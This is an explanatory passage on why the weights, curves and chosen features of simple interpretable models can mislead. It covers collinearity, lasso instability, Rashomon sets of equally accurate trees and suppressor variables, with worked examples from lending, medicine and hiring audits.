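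More data reduces this kind of instability. With 100,000 loans instead of 200, each of the lender's weights would have a standard error of 0.01, and neither would realistically come out negative. In *The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results*, Van der Lubbe, Valderas and Kontopantelis (2026) simulated datasets of 100 to 100,000 cases with inflation factors from 1 to 50. At the highest factor, their estimates of a weight whose true value was 2 were off by an average of 0.99 with 100 cases and 0.03 with 100,000. They criticize the common practice of declaring a model unsound whenever an inflation factor passes 4 or 10, regardless of the size of the dataset. Sampling error in the weights is probably a minor worry for a bank with millions of records, but a hospital that builds a score from 200 patients should take it seriously.

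### Signs that depend on the other features

A weight can also change sign for a reason that has nothing to do with sample size. Some made-up numbers show how this happens in Lipton's flu example, where the sign of the weight on vaccination depends on whether the model includes age:

| Flu cases | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 120 of 800 (15%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| 65 or under | 2 of 200 (1%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |
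| Everyone | 122 of 1,000 (12.2%) | 88 of 1,000 (8.8%) |

A linear model with vaccination as its only feature gives vaccination a weight of +3.4 percentage points, because vaccinated people get flu more often overall. If the analyst adds age, the weight becomes −5 points, because vaccinated people get flu less often within each age group. Ten million records in the same proportions would give the same two weights.

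Both weights are correct, but they make different comparisons. The first compares vaccinated people with everyone else, and the second compares them with unvaccinated people in the same age group. Whether either weight equals the effect of the vaccine is a separate, causal question. A reader who sees only "vaccination: +3.4" can easily misread it, because that line doesn't show which comparison the weight makes. To find out, the reader has to look at the whole list of features and consider what is missing from it.

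Adding a feature can equally turn a sensible-looking sign into a strange one. Sharma and colleagues analyze a model with two features, whose solution gives the second feature this weight when the outcome is standardized too:

w₂ = (ρ₂ − r ρ₁) / (1 − r²)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two features' correlations with the outcome, and r is their correlation with each other. The second feature's weight is negative whenever ρ₂ is smaller than r times ρ₁. Suppose losses have a correlation of 0.50 with card balances and 0.45 with minimum payments, and r is again 0.95. The minimum payment gets a weight of +0.45 on its own, but (0.45 − 0.475)/0.0975, or about −0.26, when the model also includes the balance. A higher minimum predicts lower losses among people who owe the same amount, but higher losses among applicants in general. A reader who takes the minus sign as reassuring will therefore be wrong about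 most applicants.

The superconductor model also had this problem. When Sharma and colleagues raised the sample size to 16,200, the weights became stable and the model fit new data about as well as its training data. But the ordinary and geometric averages of atomic mass, which carry almost the same information, still had weights with opposite signs, even though both features correlate with the outcome in the same direction. Checking only for stable weights and accurate predictions would not have revealed the problem.

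### Sizes, units and logistic regression

Even when a weight's sign is reliable, its size depends on choices unrelated to the subject, such as the unit of measurement. Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, imagine a cancer model that multiplies tumor size in square millimeters by 0.3 and percentage growth since the last test by 0.5. Tumor size seems to matter less than growth. If the clinic switches to square centimeters, the weight on tumor size becomes 30 and tumor size seems to matter far more, although the model makes the same predictions.

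Standardizing the features removes the units but ties each weight to a particular population. Suppose one lender's customers have between zero and ten late payments, while another lender turns away anyone with more than one. Even if each late payment raises the expected loss by $150 at both lenders, the standardized weight will be much smaller at the second, because late payments vary less there.

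For categories, the analyst also has to choose a baseline. Suppose the default rate is 4% for homeowners, 7% for renters and 6% for people who live with family. Living with family then has a weight of +2 points if homeowners are the baseline and −1 point if renters are. An applicant who lives with family might take the first weight as a penalty and the second as a reward, but the model predicts 6% either way.

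In logistic regression, adding a feature makes the other features' weights larger even when it is uncorrelated with them. In an ordinary linear model, adding such a feature leaves the other weights unchanged, apart from sampling noise. *Logistic Regression* (Mood, 2009) shows the effect with artificial data on who goes to university. IQ has a weight of 0.80 when it is the only feature and 0.99 when sex is added, although boys and girls in the data have the same distribution of IQ.

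The explanation lies in how the method sets its scale. Logistic regression treats a yes-or-no outcome as a hidden score that either passes a threshold or doesn't, and it fixes the variance of the unexplained part of that score at 3.29. When the analyst leaves out a useful feature, more of the score is unexplained. The method keeps the figure at 3.29 by shrinking the whole scale, and the weights shrink with it. If the omitted feature x₂ is uncorrelated with x₁, the fitted weight on x₁ is roughly

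b₁ = β₁ × √3.29 / √(3.29 + β₂² Var(x₂))

where β₁ and β₂ are the weights in the full model. In Mood's simulations, a true weight of 1 came out at 0.84 when the omitted feature also had a weight of 1, and at 0.61 when the omitted feature had a weight of 2. The formula predicts 0.88 and 0.67, so it slightly understates the shrinkage.

The gap can be much larger. In *Making apples from oranges*, Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020) describe an imaginary randomized trial in which a treatment multiplies every patient's odds of some outcome by 10. If the analyst leaves out a strong predictor of the outcome, the estimated multiplier falls to about 1.6, however many patients take part. Most of the patients are almost certain to have the outcome, or almost certain not to, with or without treatment. Multiplying their odds by 10 barely changes their probabilities, so the overall rate rises only from 50%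 to about 62%, which is a multiplier of about 1.6 in the odds. In *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, Pearce (2026) calls this behavior of odds ratios well established and notes that ratios of risks don't share it.

Mood points out that this kind of shrinkage never changes a weight's sign or the order of the weights within one model, which limits how much it can mislead a reader. But it does make comparisons of weights between models unreliable. If a lender adds a feature to its scorecard and the points for late payments go up, late payments have not necessarily become a stronger warning.

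### Curves that trade with each other

The curves in a GAM can trade with one another just as weights can, and they have more ways to do it. The simplest trade is to raise one curve by a constant and lower another by the same amount. Developers can rule this out easily. The survival model in *DNAMite* (2024), for instance, forces each curve to sum to 0 across the training data. The harder problem is concurvity, which Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define as the existence of a constant c₀ and curves g₁, …, gₚ, not all zero, such that

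c₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₚ(xₚ) = 0

for every case in the data. An analyst can multiply these curves by any number and add them to the model's own curves, and the plots change while the predictions stay the same. Real data usually satisfy the equation only approximately, which is enough to let the curves drift.

Checking the correlations between features won't reliably catch this. Siems and colleagues give an example in which one feature is a random number Z, equally likely to be positive or negative, and the other is its absolute value |Z|. Their correlation is zero, but the second feature is a V-shaped function of the first. If the outcome depends on |Z|, a GAM can use a V-shaped curve on the first feature, a straight line on the second, or any mixture of the two.

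They also trained 60 GAMs on the same California house-price data, changing only the random starting values. The curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other features, looked much the same in all 60. But the curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out, and the importance of correlated features varied considerably between models. An analyst who trained only one model would have seen a clean set of curves with no sign of this variation.

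Different algorithms can disagree even more. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of GAM on the Broward County data about reoffending. They measured accuracy by how often a model ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen person who didn't reoffend. Three of the models scored 74.5%, 74.3% and 74.2%, and these differences were far smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The most accurate of the three showed almost no effect of race, while the other two showed a clear effect. Those two also differed on length of stay in jail, with a flat curve in one and a steeply rising curve in the other. A court that commissioned just one of these models could form a confident but unjustified view of what the data show about race.

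Correlated features only partly explain such disagreements, because each algorithm also favors certain shapes. In data on intensive-care patients, two kinds of GAM showed the risk of death dropping sharply at exactly 332 on a measure of how well the lungs take up oxygen. Doctors usually skip this test for healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing results with the average, 332. A third kind of GAM, which can draw only smooth curves, did not show the drop and distorted the estimated risk on either side of it.

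Models that fit almost equally well can still agree on general patterns. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) plots 100 sets of curves for intensive-care data, from models whose loss was within about 1% of the best. Many of them followed the same general pattern. A broad rise or fall that appears across many such models deserves more trust than one seen in a single plot.

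Siems and colleagues propose a penalty that discourages correlation between the curves. On the California data, it reduced the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 but increased prediction error by about 10%. The curves for population and households became nearly flat, and feature importance varied less overall. For strongly correlated pairs, such as longitude and latitude, the penalty tended to make each model rely on one feature and make little use of the other, and the random start determined which.

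In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) object that this choice is arbitrary when either feature would do. In one test, they generated an outcome from three features, then replaced one of them with another feature that nearly determined the replaced one. The model now had a curve for a feature that played no direct part in the outcome, yet its prediction error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, which is within the variation between runs. The penalty makes the plots tidier, but it can't recover information that the data don't contain. Zhang et al. also show that curves with little correlation can still depend on each other in ways that the penalty doesn't measure.

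### What the remedies fix

Analysts have long known about the problem of correlated features and have several remedies for it. One is ridge regression, which discourages large opposing weights by adding a penalty, (α/2) × (the sum of the squared weights), to the error that the fitting procedure minimizes. With α = 0.1, the standard error of each weight in the lender's example falls from 0.23 to 0.08. The weights average 0.19 instead of 0.2, and a given weight is negative in only about one sample in a hundred.

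Ridge regression works well in this example because the true weights are equal and it pulls the weights of similar features together. Suppose the true weights were 0.4 on the balance and 0 on the minimum payment. Ridge regression with the same α would then give about 0.26 and 0.12 on average, and the reader would believe in an effect of minimum payments that doesn't exist. Sharma and colleagues add that the pattern of weights can change drastically with α while the predictions stay equally accurate. People usually choose the α that predicts best, which gives no reason to prefer one of these patterns as a description of the world.

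Grouping the features is a more modest option and often a better one. The lender can average the standardized balance and minimum payment into one feature called "card debt", which has a weight of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.07. The model then reports only the combined effect, which can be estimated well from the data, and not how that effect divides between the two features, which can't. Grouping makes sense here because both features measure nearly the same thing. An average of age and years at the current address would be hard to explain.

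When one of the two features is dropped, most of its weight shifts to the other. The lasso, a fitting method that sets many weights to exactly zero, drops one automatically. If only the balance remained, it would get a weight of about 0.39, nearly twice its true value, and a reader would have no way to tell that the weight was too high. For this reason, Van der Lubbe and colleagues warn against removing features just to lower an inflation factor.

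Some developers instead fix the signs in advance. Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, observe that correlations between features often produce signs that experts disagree with, and their method lets developers require a particular sign for any weight. For curves, the equivalent is a monotonicity constraint, which allows a curve only to rise or only to fall. With such a constraint, a lender can guarantee applicants that having one fewer late payment will never cause an application to fail, however unlucky the training sample.

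However, a sign that the developer required is an assumption, and readers can easily mistake it for a finding. If the lender forbids negative weights on late payments, the scorecard will never show one, even if the records support it. The constraint also doesn't resolve the underlying ambiguity. In the example with 200 loans, nearly two samples in five would have given one feature a negative weight. With the constraint, that weight becomes zero and the other feature gets a weight of about 0.4, so the reader concludes that one of two equally important features is irrelevant. In the flu model without age, a rule that vaccination must not raise the predicted risk would set vaccination's weight to zero and hide the only clue that an important feature was missing. Ustun and Rudin themselves cite a warning that people tend to find a statement understandable when they already believe it. Developers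 who use sign constraints should therefore report which signs they imposed and whether the model had the same signs when fitted without the constraints.

The last remedy is to report a range for each weight. For the lender, a fitted weight of 0.2 would come with a 95% interval from about −0.24 to 0.64, so its sign is in doubt. These intervals are reliable when the model includes the right features. In the simulations by van der Lubbe and colleagues, about 95% of them contained the true weight even at the highest level of correlation. *DNAMite* does something similar for curves by training models on different splits of the data and drawing a band around their average. Separate intervals don't show that the two errors offset each other, so the lender should also give the interval for the sum. A scorecard with whole-number points usually has no room for these intervals, so its users see "1 point"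 and can't tell how easily it could have been 0 or 2.

Intervals account only for sampling error. When van der Lubbe and colleagues left a relevant feature out of their simulated models, correlation made the resulting bias worse, and the intervals contained the true weight less often. With enough records, the flu model without age would have a narrow interval around +3.4 and the model with age would have a narrow interval around −5, but neither would show that the other model gives the opposite sign. Readers can learn that the sign depends on whether age is included only if the analyst publishes both models.

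## Many different simple models that predict equally well

Suppose a lender lets an algorithm pick five features out of a hundred and publishes the resulting formula. The formula shows only that the algorithm could do without the other ninety-five, but most readers will conclude that those features don't matter for repayment. Some may be useless, but others may repeat information that the chosen five already supply, or improve the predictions by slightly less than the algorithm's penalty for an extra feature. All ninety-five have a weight of zero, so a reader can't tell these cases apart.

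### How the lasso chooses between similar features

The lasso looks for the weights that minimize

½ × (average squared error) + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where λ is the price of each unit of weight. Take the lender's card balances and minimum payments again, with a correlation of 0.95. The lasso charges the same for a total weight of 0.3 whether the model puts all of it on balances or 0.15 on each feature. Unlike ridge regression, it has no preference for sharing the weight out, which leaves the decision to small differences in how well each feature fits the sample.

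Suppose that in a sample of 200 loans, with everything standardized, losses have a correlation of 0.40 with balances and 0.38 with minimum payments, and that λ is 0.1. The solution works out like this:

1. Balances fit slightly better, so they get weight first. The penalty takes 0.10 off their correlation with losses, which leaves a weight of 0.30.
2. That weight already accounts for most of what minimum payments could explain. The link between minimum payments and the remaining error is 0.38 − 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.095.
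3. A feature gets a weight only if this remaining link is larger than λ. Since 0.095 is less than 0.1, minimum payments get zero.

If the two correlations were swapped, the lasso would give minimum payments a coefficient of 0.30 and balances a coefficient of zero. In a sample of 200 loans, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.02 between the correlations of two equally useful features that overlap this much, and in about half of such samples the lasso drops one of them.

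A few borrowers can determine whether the formula uses balances or minimum payments. A borrower whose standardized balance is 0.5 higher than their standardized minimum payment, and whose loan lost two standard deviations more than average, adds 0.5 × 2 / 200 = 0.005 to the gap in favor of balances. If the 0.5 difference had been in the other direction for four such borrowers, the gap would have been −0.02 instead of +0.02, and the published formula would have listed minimum payments. Yet the two formulas' predictions typically differ by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

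An exact search for the best short model, like the one RiskSLIM performs, finds the model with the best score on the sample. But the runner-up may use different features, and the difference between their scores may be smaller than the sampling error.

### Ten samples of house prices

Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*), examined which features the lasso chose when predicting the logarithm of home values. Their data covered 51,808 owner-occupied homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey, with 150 features and twelve markers for missing answers. When fitted to 10,000 of the homes, the lasso explained 43.3% of the variation in value among the rest, compared with 41.7% for an ordinary regression. The lasso did not use the number of dining rooms, and Mullainathan and Spiess ask whether dining rooms are therefore unimportant for house prices.

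To test how far such a conclusion can be trusted, they randomly divided all the homes into ten separate parts of about 5,000 and fitted the lasso to each. They used the same λ for all ten models, chosen beforehand on a random tenth of the homes, so changes in λ could not explain any differences between the models.

Each model left out more than half of the features, but the ten models left out different ones. A chart in the article has a row for each feature and a column for each part, with a black cell wherever the lasso used the feature. If the lasso had chosen the same features every time, each row would be entirely black or entirely white. Instead, Mullainathan and Spiess found "few stable patterns overall". The chart doesn't name the features, so readers can see how much the selection changed but not which features replaced which. Accuracy hardly changed, and Mullainathan and Spiess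 describe the share of variation explained as "roughly constant" across the ten parts, though they don't give the ten figures.

They attribute the result to overlap between features. A house with more rooms usually has more floor space, so a model can use either feature and make similar predictions. In an ordinary regression, this overlap would produce large standard errors, and the reader would see that the coefficients were uncertain. The lasso's output normally has no standard errors, and statisticians have shown that reliable ones can be impossible to get after an algorithm has chosen the features. A zero for dining rooms therefore looks as definite as any other number in the formula.

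In large samples, the lasso finds the right features if only a few features matter and no irrelevant feature is even moderately related to the relevant ones as a group. Mullainathan and Spiess think the instability shows that these conditions are unrealistic for house prices. The same is probably true for loan applications, since income, debts, age and payment history tend to be correlated.

### Trees that start with a different question

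In a decision tree, a close choice between two questions can affect everything below it. Suppose a lender has 200 past loans, half of which ended in default. A tree that asked only about late payments would misclassify 60 borrowers, and one that asked only about high balances would misclassify 61. An algorithm that picks the best first question will start with late payments. Then the lender discovers that two borrowers who defaulted had no late payments, although its records said they did. After the correction, late payments misclassify 62 borrowers, so the tree starts with balances instead.

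The algorithm now chooses its second questions for different groups of people, such as those with low balances rather than those without late payments. Both the later questions and their cut-offs may change, even though the finished tree is about as accurate as before. A reader who took the first question to be the most important fact about borrowers would have changed their mind because of two clerical errors.

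In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong, Rudin and colleagues (2022) measured how small changes in the data affect which decision trees predict well. One dataset had 1,417 survey answers about whether people would accept a coupon for an expensive restaurant. They removed 1% of the records, about 14 people who all shared some feature, such as an income of at least $12,500. The best tree for the remaining records could differ from the best tree for the full data, but trees that did well on the full data usually still did well on the remaining records.

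They also prove a limit on how much worse the new tree can be. A tree's score is its error rate plus a penalty for each leaf, so lower is better. Removing a share q of the records changes each tree's score by at most q. The new best tree's score on the full data is therefore at most 2q higher than the old one's, which is 0.02 when q is 1%. So a small change in the data can change which tree is best, but the new best tree must already have been nearly as good.

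### How many good models there are

The Rashomon set is the collection of all such nearly-as-good models. The statistician Leo Breiman named the effect after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. In symbols, a model f belongs to the set if

Obj(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × Obj(f*)

Here f* is the best model of its kind, Obj is the penalized score, and ε is a margin the analyst chooses. With ε = 0.1, the set contains every model whose score is within 10% of the best.

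Xin and colleagues wrote the first program that lists the whole set for sparse decision trees. Their reported running times and search rates imply these approximate sizes, with a penalty of 0.01 per leaf and a margin of 10%:

| Dataset | Records | Yes-or-no features | Trees in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk2 (a small test problem) | 169 | 11 | 106 million |
| Expensive restaurant coupons | 1,417 | 15 | 440 million |
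| COMPAS (rearrest) | 6,907 | 12 | 265,000 |
| FICO (loan default) | 10,459 | 17 | 81,000 |

With a smaller penalty of 0.005 and a margin of 15%, the Rashomon set for the COMPAS data contains about a trillion trees, or roughly 145 million for each person in the records. Theoretical work cited in *VAR* (2025) suggests that this is normal, because noise in the data leads to large Rashomon sets and a limited number of records is never enough to show which of several good models is best.

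These counts overstate the variety in two ways. Some of the trees make identical decisions and differ only in the order of their questions, like the two versions of the tree with questions about Ben's collateral and guarantor. A 10% margin is also fairly generous. Suppose the best tree is wrong about 32% of people and has four leaves, so its score is 0.32 + 0.04 = 0.36. The limit is then 0.396, which allows a four-leaf tree that is wrong about 35.6% of people. A court might well not regard a tree that makes 3.6 more mistakes per hundred defendants as equally good.

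Analysts who look for alternatives by refitting their model will usually find far too few. In 46 seconds on the Monk2 data, a program by Xin and colleagues found about 100 million trees in the set of near-optimal trees, while one sampling method found 488 distinct trees, many of them outside the set. Xin and colleagues also ran an optimal-tree algorithm on random samples of three quarters of each dataset. Many of the samples gave either the same tree again or one too poor to belong to the set. An analyst who kept getting the same tree could easily conclude that no other tree was nearly as good.

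### When good models disagree about a person

The choice between two equally accurate models can decide whether someone gets a loan. The lender declines Ana because she scores 3 points on its card, one of them for her high balances. Suppose a second card is just as accurate but replaces the line about balances with "minimum monthly payments above $100". Ana's minimum payment is $86, so she scores 2 and gets the loan.

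Suppose each card would have been wrong on 150 of 1,000 past borrowers, and the two cards disagree on 60 of the 1,000. The outcome is yes or no, so exactly one card is right whenever they disagree. Since both cards make the same number of mistakes, each must be right on 30 of those 60 borrowers. For people like Ana, on whom the cards disagree, each card is therefore no more accurate than a coin toss. The cards' overall accuracy of 85% gives no reason to prefer the one that turned her down.

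The lender can truthfully tell Ana that it refused her because of her late payment and high balances, but she would probably also want to know that she would have qualified under an equally accurate card. The lender can reply that it has to use some rule, that it applies the same one to everyone, and that using the other card would have meant refusing someone else. This is a reasonable defense of using a single card, but it doesn't justify telling Ana that the data show she is a bad risk.

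A lender can compare many good scorecards and send an application to a loan officer when the scorecards disagree. If 97 of 100 good scorecards refuse an applicant, switching to another is unlikely to change the decision, but if 55 refuse, the officer should look for information that the scorecards leave out. The lender should interpret these counts carefully, because they depend on how close to the best accuracy a scorecard must be to count as good, and on how many near-copies of each scorecard are included. Human review also costs money, and the officer may be no better than the scorecards at judging these cases.

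### An arbitrary choice or a useful one

Critics see the published model as an arbitrary choice among many that predict equally well, even though the lender or court presents it as the explanation. Mullainathan and Spiess write that an algorithm's choice between very different models can "come down to the flip of a coin". The model's clarity makes the problem worse, because people are more likely to draw conclusions from five plain lines than from a formula they can't read.

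Rudin and colleagues see having many good models as an advantage. Xin and colleagues argue that algorithms should return all the good models, instead of just one, and let people choose among them. A lender could then pick a scorecard that applicants find easy to understand, or one whose plus and minus signs agree with what loan officers know, and lose almost no accuracy.

Newer programs make this kind of choice more practical. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, list the trees from best to worst, so a user who stops early still has the best ones. For each of the ten million best trees on one dataset, they measured the difference between two groups' true positive rates, the share of real positives that the model identifies. The user can then choose from the trees with the best trade-offs between accuracy and this measure of fairness.

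With ten million candidates, some trees will look fair by luck, so the user should check the chosen one on new data. Having so many models to choose from also gives more power to whoever chooses. A lender that wants a scorecard without an awkward feature can often find one, but the remaining features may carry the same information. Gillis and Spiess illustrate this for race with simulated mortgages.

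The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is about building a model and the other is about reading one. Rudin and colleagues are right that choosing deliberately from many good models is better than accepting whichever one an algorithm returns. But the critics are right about how to read a card that comes without its alternatives. If the lender picks balances over minimum payments because applicants find them easier to understand, the card doesn't show that balances matter more for repayment. A lender can partly satisfy both views by publishing two or three different cards of similar accuracy and explaining its choice.

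### Measuring importance across the whole set

Researchers have also tried to measure a feature's importance across all the good models instead of in just one. Xin and colleagues start by measuring how much a single tree relies on the feature. They swap the feature's values between two halves of the data, so each person gets someone else's value. They then add the penalty for leaves to the tree's error before and after the swap, and divide the new total by the old one. If swapping late payments raises the total from 0.15 to 0.24, the tree's reliance on late payments is 0.24/0.15 = 1.6. A reliance of about 1 means the tree barely uses the feature.

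They then repeat this for every tree in the Rashomon set and report the lowest and highest values. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good tree depends on the feature, and if the highest is close to 1, none depends on it much. In data on coupons for bars, two features that record how often people go to bars had the highest minimum and maximum values, so all the good trees depended on them. In the COMPAS data, some of the good trees depended heavily on features about prior offenses.

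These ranges can mislead when features overlap. If some good models use only balances and others use only minimum payments, both features have a range that starts at 1. A reader might conclude that the lender could ignore card debt, even though every good model uses it in one form or the other. The analyst has to swap both features at once to see that the models depend on card debt.

Listing the whole set may also be too slow, and Arslan and colleagues tested how many trees an analyst really needs. They drew 20 random resamples of each of 29 datasets and ranked the features by how much worse the trees got without each one. They used the ranking from the best 10,000 trees as the standard:

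| | Best tree alone | Best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets where the top five features closely matched | 19 of 29 | 26 of 29 |
| Datasets where the full ranking closely matched | 5 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

The best tree alone was therefore a fair guide to the top five features in about two thirds of the datasets, but a poor guide to the full ranking in most of them. A hundred trees did much better but still missed the full ranking in 12 datasets.

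For linear models and scoring systems, analysts can count how many of the good models use each feature. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) does this for 1,000 near-optimal models, using artificial data with 1,000 features and a limit of ten features per model. Feature 599 turned up in place of feature 600, but the two had similar importance scores. This suggests that they are nearly interchangeable, which readers could not have learned from a single published model.

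All these methods compare models fitted to the same records, and a feature's importance can also change from one sample to the next. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) notes that analysts can report importance as a range, a cloud of points or a full distribution, and examines what happens when an important feature is missing from the records. For example, if lending records include card debt and late payments but not job loss, comparing models fitted to them cannot show how important job loss is.

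### Stability selection

Stability selection, an older method, directly tests whether the choice of features changes with the sample. The analyst runs the lasso on many random subsamples and keeps the features that it picks most often. Seeing that a feature was picked in 95 of 100 subsamples gives a reader much better grounds for trusting it than seeing a single formula.

But the method can fail badly when features are near-duplicates. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) describes a proof by Faletto and Bien for a model with two highly correlated, equally important features and a third that matters less. As the dataset grows, the lasso picks each of the two important features in about half of the subsamples and the weaker feature in nearly all of them. If the lender keeps only the features picked at least 60% of the time, its scorecard could include years at the current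 address and leave out card debt, the stronger predictor.

Several recent papers try to make the lasso's choice among overlapping features more stable. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* transforms the features so that they no longer overlap before it runs the lasso. The choices become more stable, but a transformed feature is not quite the one the applicant knows. *A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) instead penalizes the weights more heavily on features that rank lower in predictive power, after adjusting the ranking for correlation, which makes the lasso more likely to choose the same feature each time. But if two features are equally good, consistently choosing one can hide the fact that the other would have done about as well.

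*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) instead counts the subsamples in which the chosen features contain nearly the same information as a given feature, even if the lasso didn't pick that feature. Balances and minimum payments would each score close to 1, because the lasso picks one or the other in nearly every subsample. The method also scores groups of features and gives a group zero if its members are redundant, so the pair together would score close to zero. From these scores, a reader could tell that the model needs one of the two features and that it matters little which.

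## Weights on features that are unrelated to the outcome

A feature can be uninformative about the outcome even if every good model uses it and gives it much the same weight in every sample. The models may use it only to correct another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, and in the simplest case it is unrelated to the outcome. A reader who sees its consistent weight would probably conclude that it is informative.

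The smallest example comes from brain research. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine two sensors. One picks up the brain signal that the researchers want, s, mixed with a disturbance d, such as the patient's heartbeat. The other picks up only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The best model is x₁ − x₂, which equals s. Its weights are 1 and −1, so anyone who judges a sensor by the size of its weight will conclude that both sensors record the signal equally well. But x₂ contains none of it. A reader can infer from the two weights only that at least one of the sensors picks up the signal. Weights can also be small where the signal is strong, and Haufe and colleagues worry that a surgeon who relies on them to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

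### How much weight a suppressor can get

Usually a second measurement matches the disturbance only in part. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the best weights for this case (XAI is short for explainable AI). The outcome y is +1 or −1, equally often, and the features are

x₁ = y + h₁
x₂ = h₂

Here h₁ and h₂ are random noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. Since x₂ is pure noise, nobody could use it alone to predict y better than by guessing. The best weights follow in three steps:

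1. Subtracting k times x₂ from x₁ leaves y + (h₁ − k h₂).
2. The variance of the remaining noise is s₁² − 2kcs₁s₂ + k²s₂².
3. This is smallest when k = cs₁/s₂, which leaves a variance of s₁²(1 − c²).

The ratio of the weights, w₂/w₁, is therefore −cs₁/s₂. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, s₁/s₂ is about 1.26, and with a correlation of 0.8, w₂/w₁ is −1.01. The irrelevant feature gets slightly more weight than the informative one. Adding it to a model with x₁ alone also reduces the error rate from about 13% to about 3%. In another example, Haufe and colleagues chose the noise so that the irrelevant feature gets twice the weight of the informative one.

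These ratios depend partly on units. Standardizing the features shrinks the ratio of −1.01 to −0.53. With two standardized features, a pure suppressor's weight is always −r times the weight of the feature it corrects, where r is the correlation between them. A suppressor with a correlation of only 0.2 gets a weight a fifth as large, which is less likely to mislead readers. But a suppressor that corrects many informative features at once can still have a larger weight than any of them.

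More data stabilized the weights on card balances and minimum payments, but it doesn't remove a suppressor's weight, which converges to a nonzero value because that value gives the best predictions. In the example above, only one ratio of the two weights gives the best predictions. Haufe and colleagues stress that such weights do not indicate a badly fitted model.

### Blood pressure and age

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Healthy blood pressure rises with age, however, so a model has to take age into account. Suppose a healthy person's blood pressure is 100 plus half their age, the disease adds 20, and 10% of people have it at every age:

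| Age | Blood pressure if healthy | Blood pressure if ill |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 120 | 140 |
| 60 | 130 | 150 |
| 80 | 140 | 160 |

A reading of 140 means illness at 40 and good health at 80, so no single cut-off works for everyone. The formula

score = blood pressure − 0.5 × age

works perfectly, because every healthy person scores 100 and every ill person scores 120. A reader who sees that each year of age takes half a point off the score may well conclude that the disease is rarer among older people, which is false.

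Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* that a doctor who already knows that age is unrelated to the disease may instead mistakenly distrust the model because it gives weight to age. The hospital would then stop using a model that makes no errors.

### Sparse models and additive models

A short model can still include suppressors. Algorithms for sparse models drop features that add little accuracy, but a suppressor can add a lot. In the two-feature example, the irrelevant feature cuts the error rate by about ten percentage points, and under Rudin's example penalty, a cut of one point is enough to keep a feature.

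For their brain-imaging paper, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from a grid of 64 sensors. The signal reached the two left corners of the grid and a strong disturbance reached the two top corners, so the top right corner had disturbance but no signal. They then compared the weights of several models with the true map of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 for ordinary logistic regression, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. The penalties helped, but all three models gave large weights to the top right corner. These weights were so stable from one dataset to the next that they would have passed a significance test.

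*Explainable AI needs formalization* acknowledges that sparsity has the advantage of leaving fewer features to investigate. A hospital can check the role of each line much more easily on a five-line score than on one with 500 lines.

*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) shows that GAMs have the same problem. If healthy blood pressure rose only after 50, a GAM's curve for age would be flat up to 50 and then fall. A reader might conclude that people become less prone to the disease after 50. In hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database, Clark and colleagues found that a GAM used one feature to predict death although it was uninformative by itself. Another feature was somewhat informative, but the GAM used it in the opposite direction. A tree can also mislead if it sorts patients by age and then applies a different blood pressure cut-off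 to each group, since a reader could think the splits on age separate patients by risk.

### Weights on protected attributes

An auditor who checks a hiring model for discrimination will probably look first for a weight on sex or race. *Explainable AI needs formalization* warns that such a weight may mean either that the attribute is informative about job performance in the employer's records or that the model is removing the attribute's influence from another feature.

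Suppose interviewers rate women 10 points lower than men who would do the job equally well. The best formula for predicting performance is then the interview rating plus 10 points for women. The added points correct for the interviewers' bias, but an auditor who sees them might conclude that the model favors women and tell the employer to delete them. The model would then score women 10 points lower than men who would perform equally well.

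The same formula could also come from a company with fair interviews whose records show women performing better than men with the same rating. There the model does use sex as evidence about performance. The auditor can't tell from the formula which company it came from, but can find out by comparing men's and women's ratings and performance in the records. Women will have lower ratings than men and equal performance if the interviews are biased, and equal ratings and better performance if the interviews are fair. This check works only if the performance records are fair. If supervisors undervalue women as much as the interviewers do, the model won't include the 10 points, and the auditor will see no weight on sex to investigate.

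### Whether a simple model can be read without its data

Haufe and colleagues conclude from examples like these that no trained model, however simple, can be interpreted unambiguously unless the reader knows the causal structure of its training data. In a second town, healthy blood pressure might be the same at every age but the disease rarer among older people. The best formula there could also be blood pressure minus half of age. The weight on age would then add separate evidence, whereas in the original town it removes a disturbance from the blood pressure reading. Someone who has only the formula cannot know which town it came from. The sleep apnea score is ambiguous in the same way. It subtracts 6 points for being female, and the card doesn't show whether women have apnea less often or whether the points correct for another feature.

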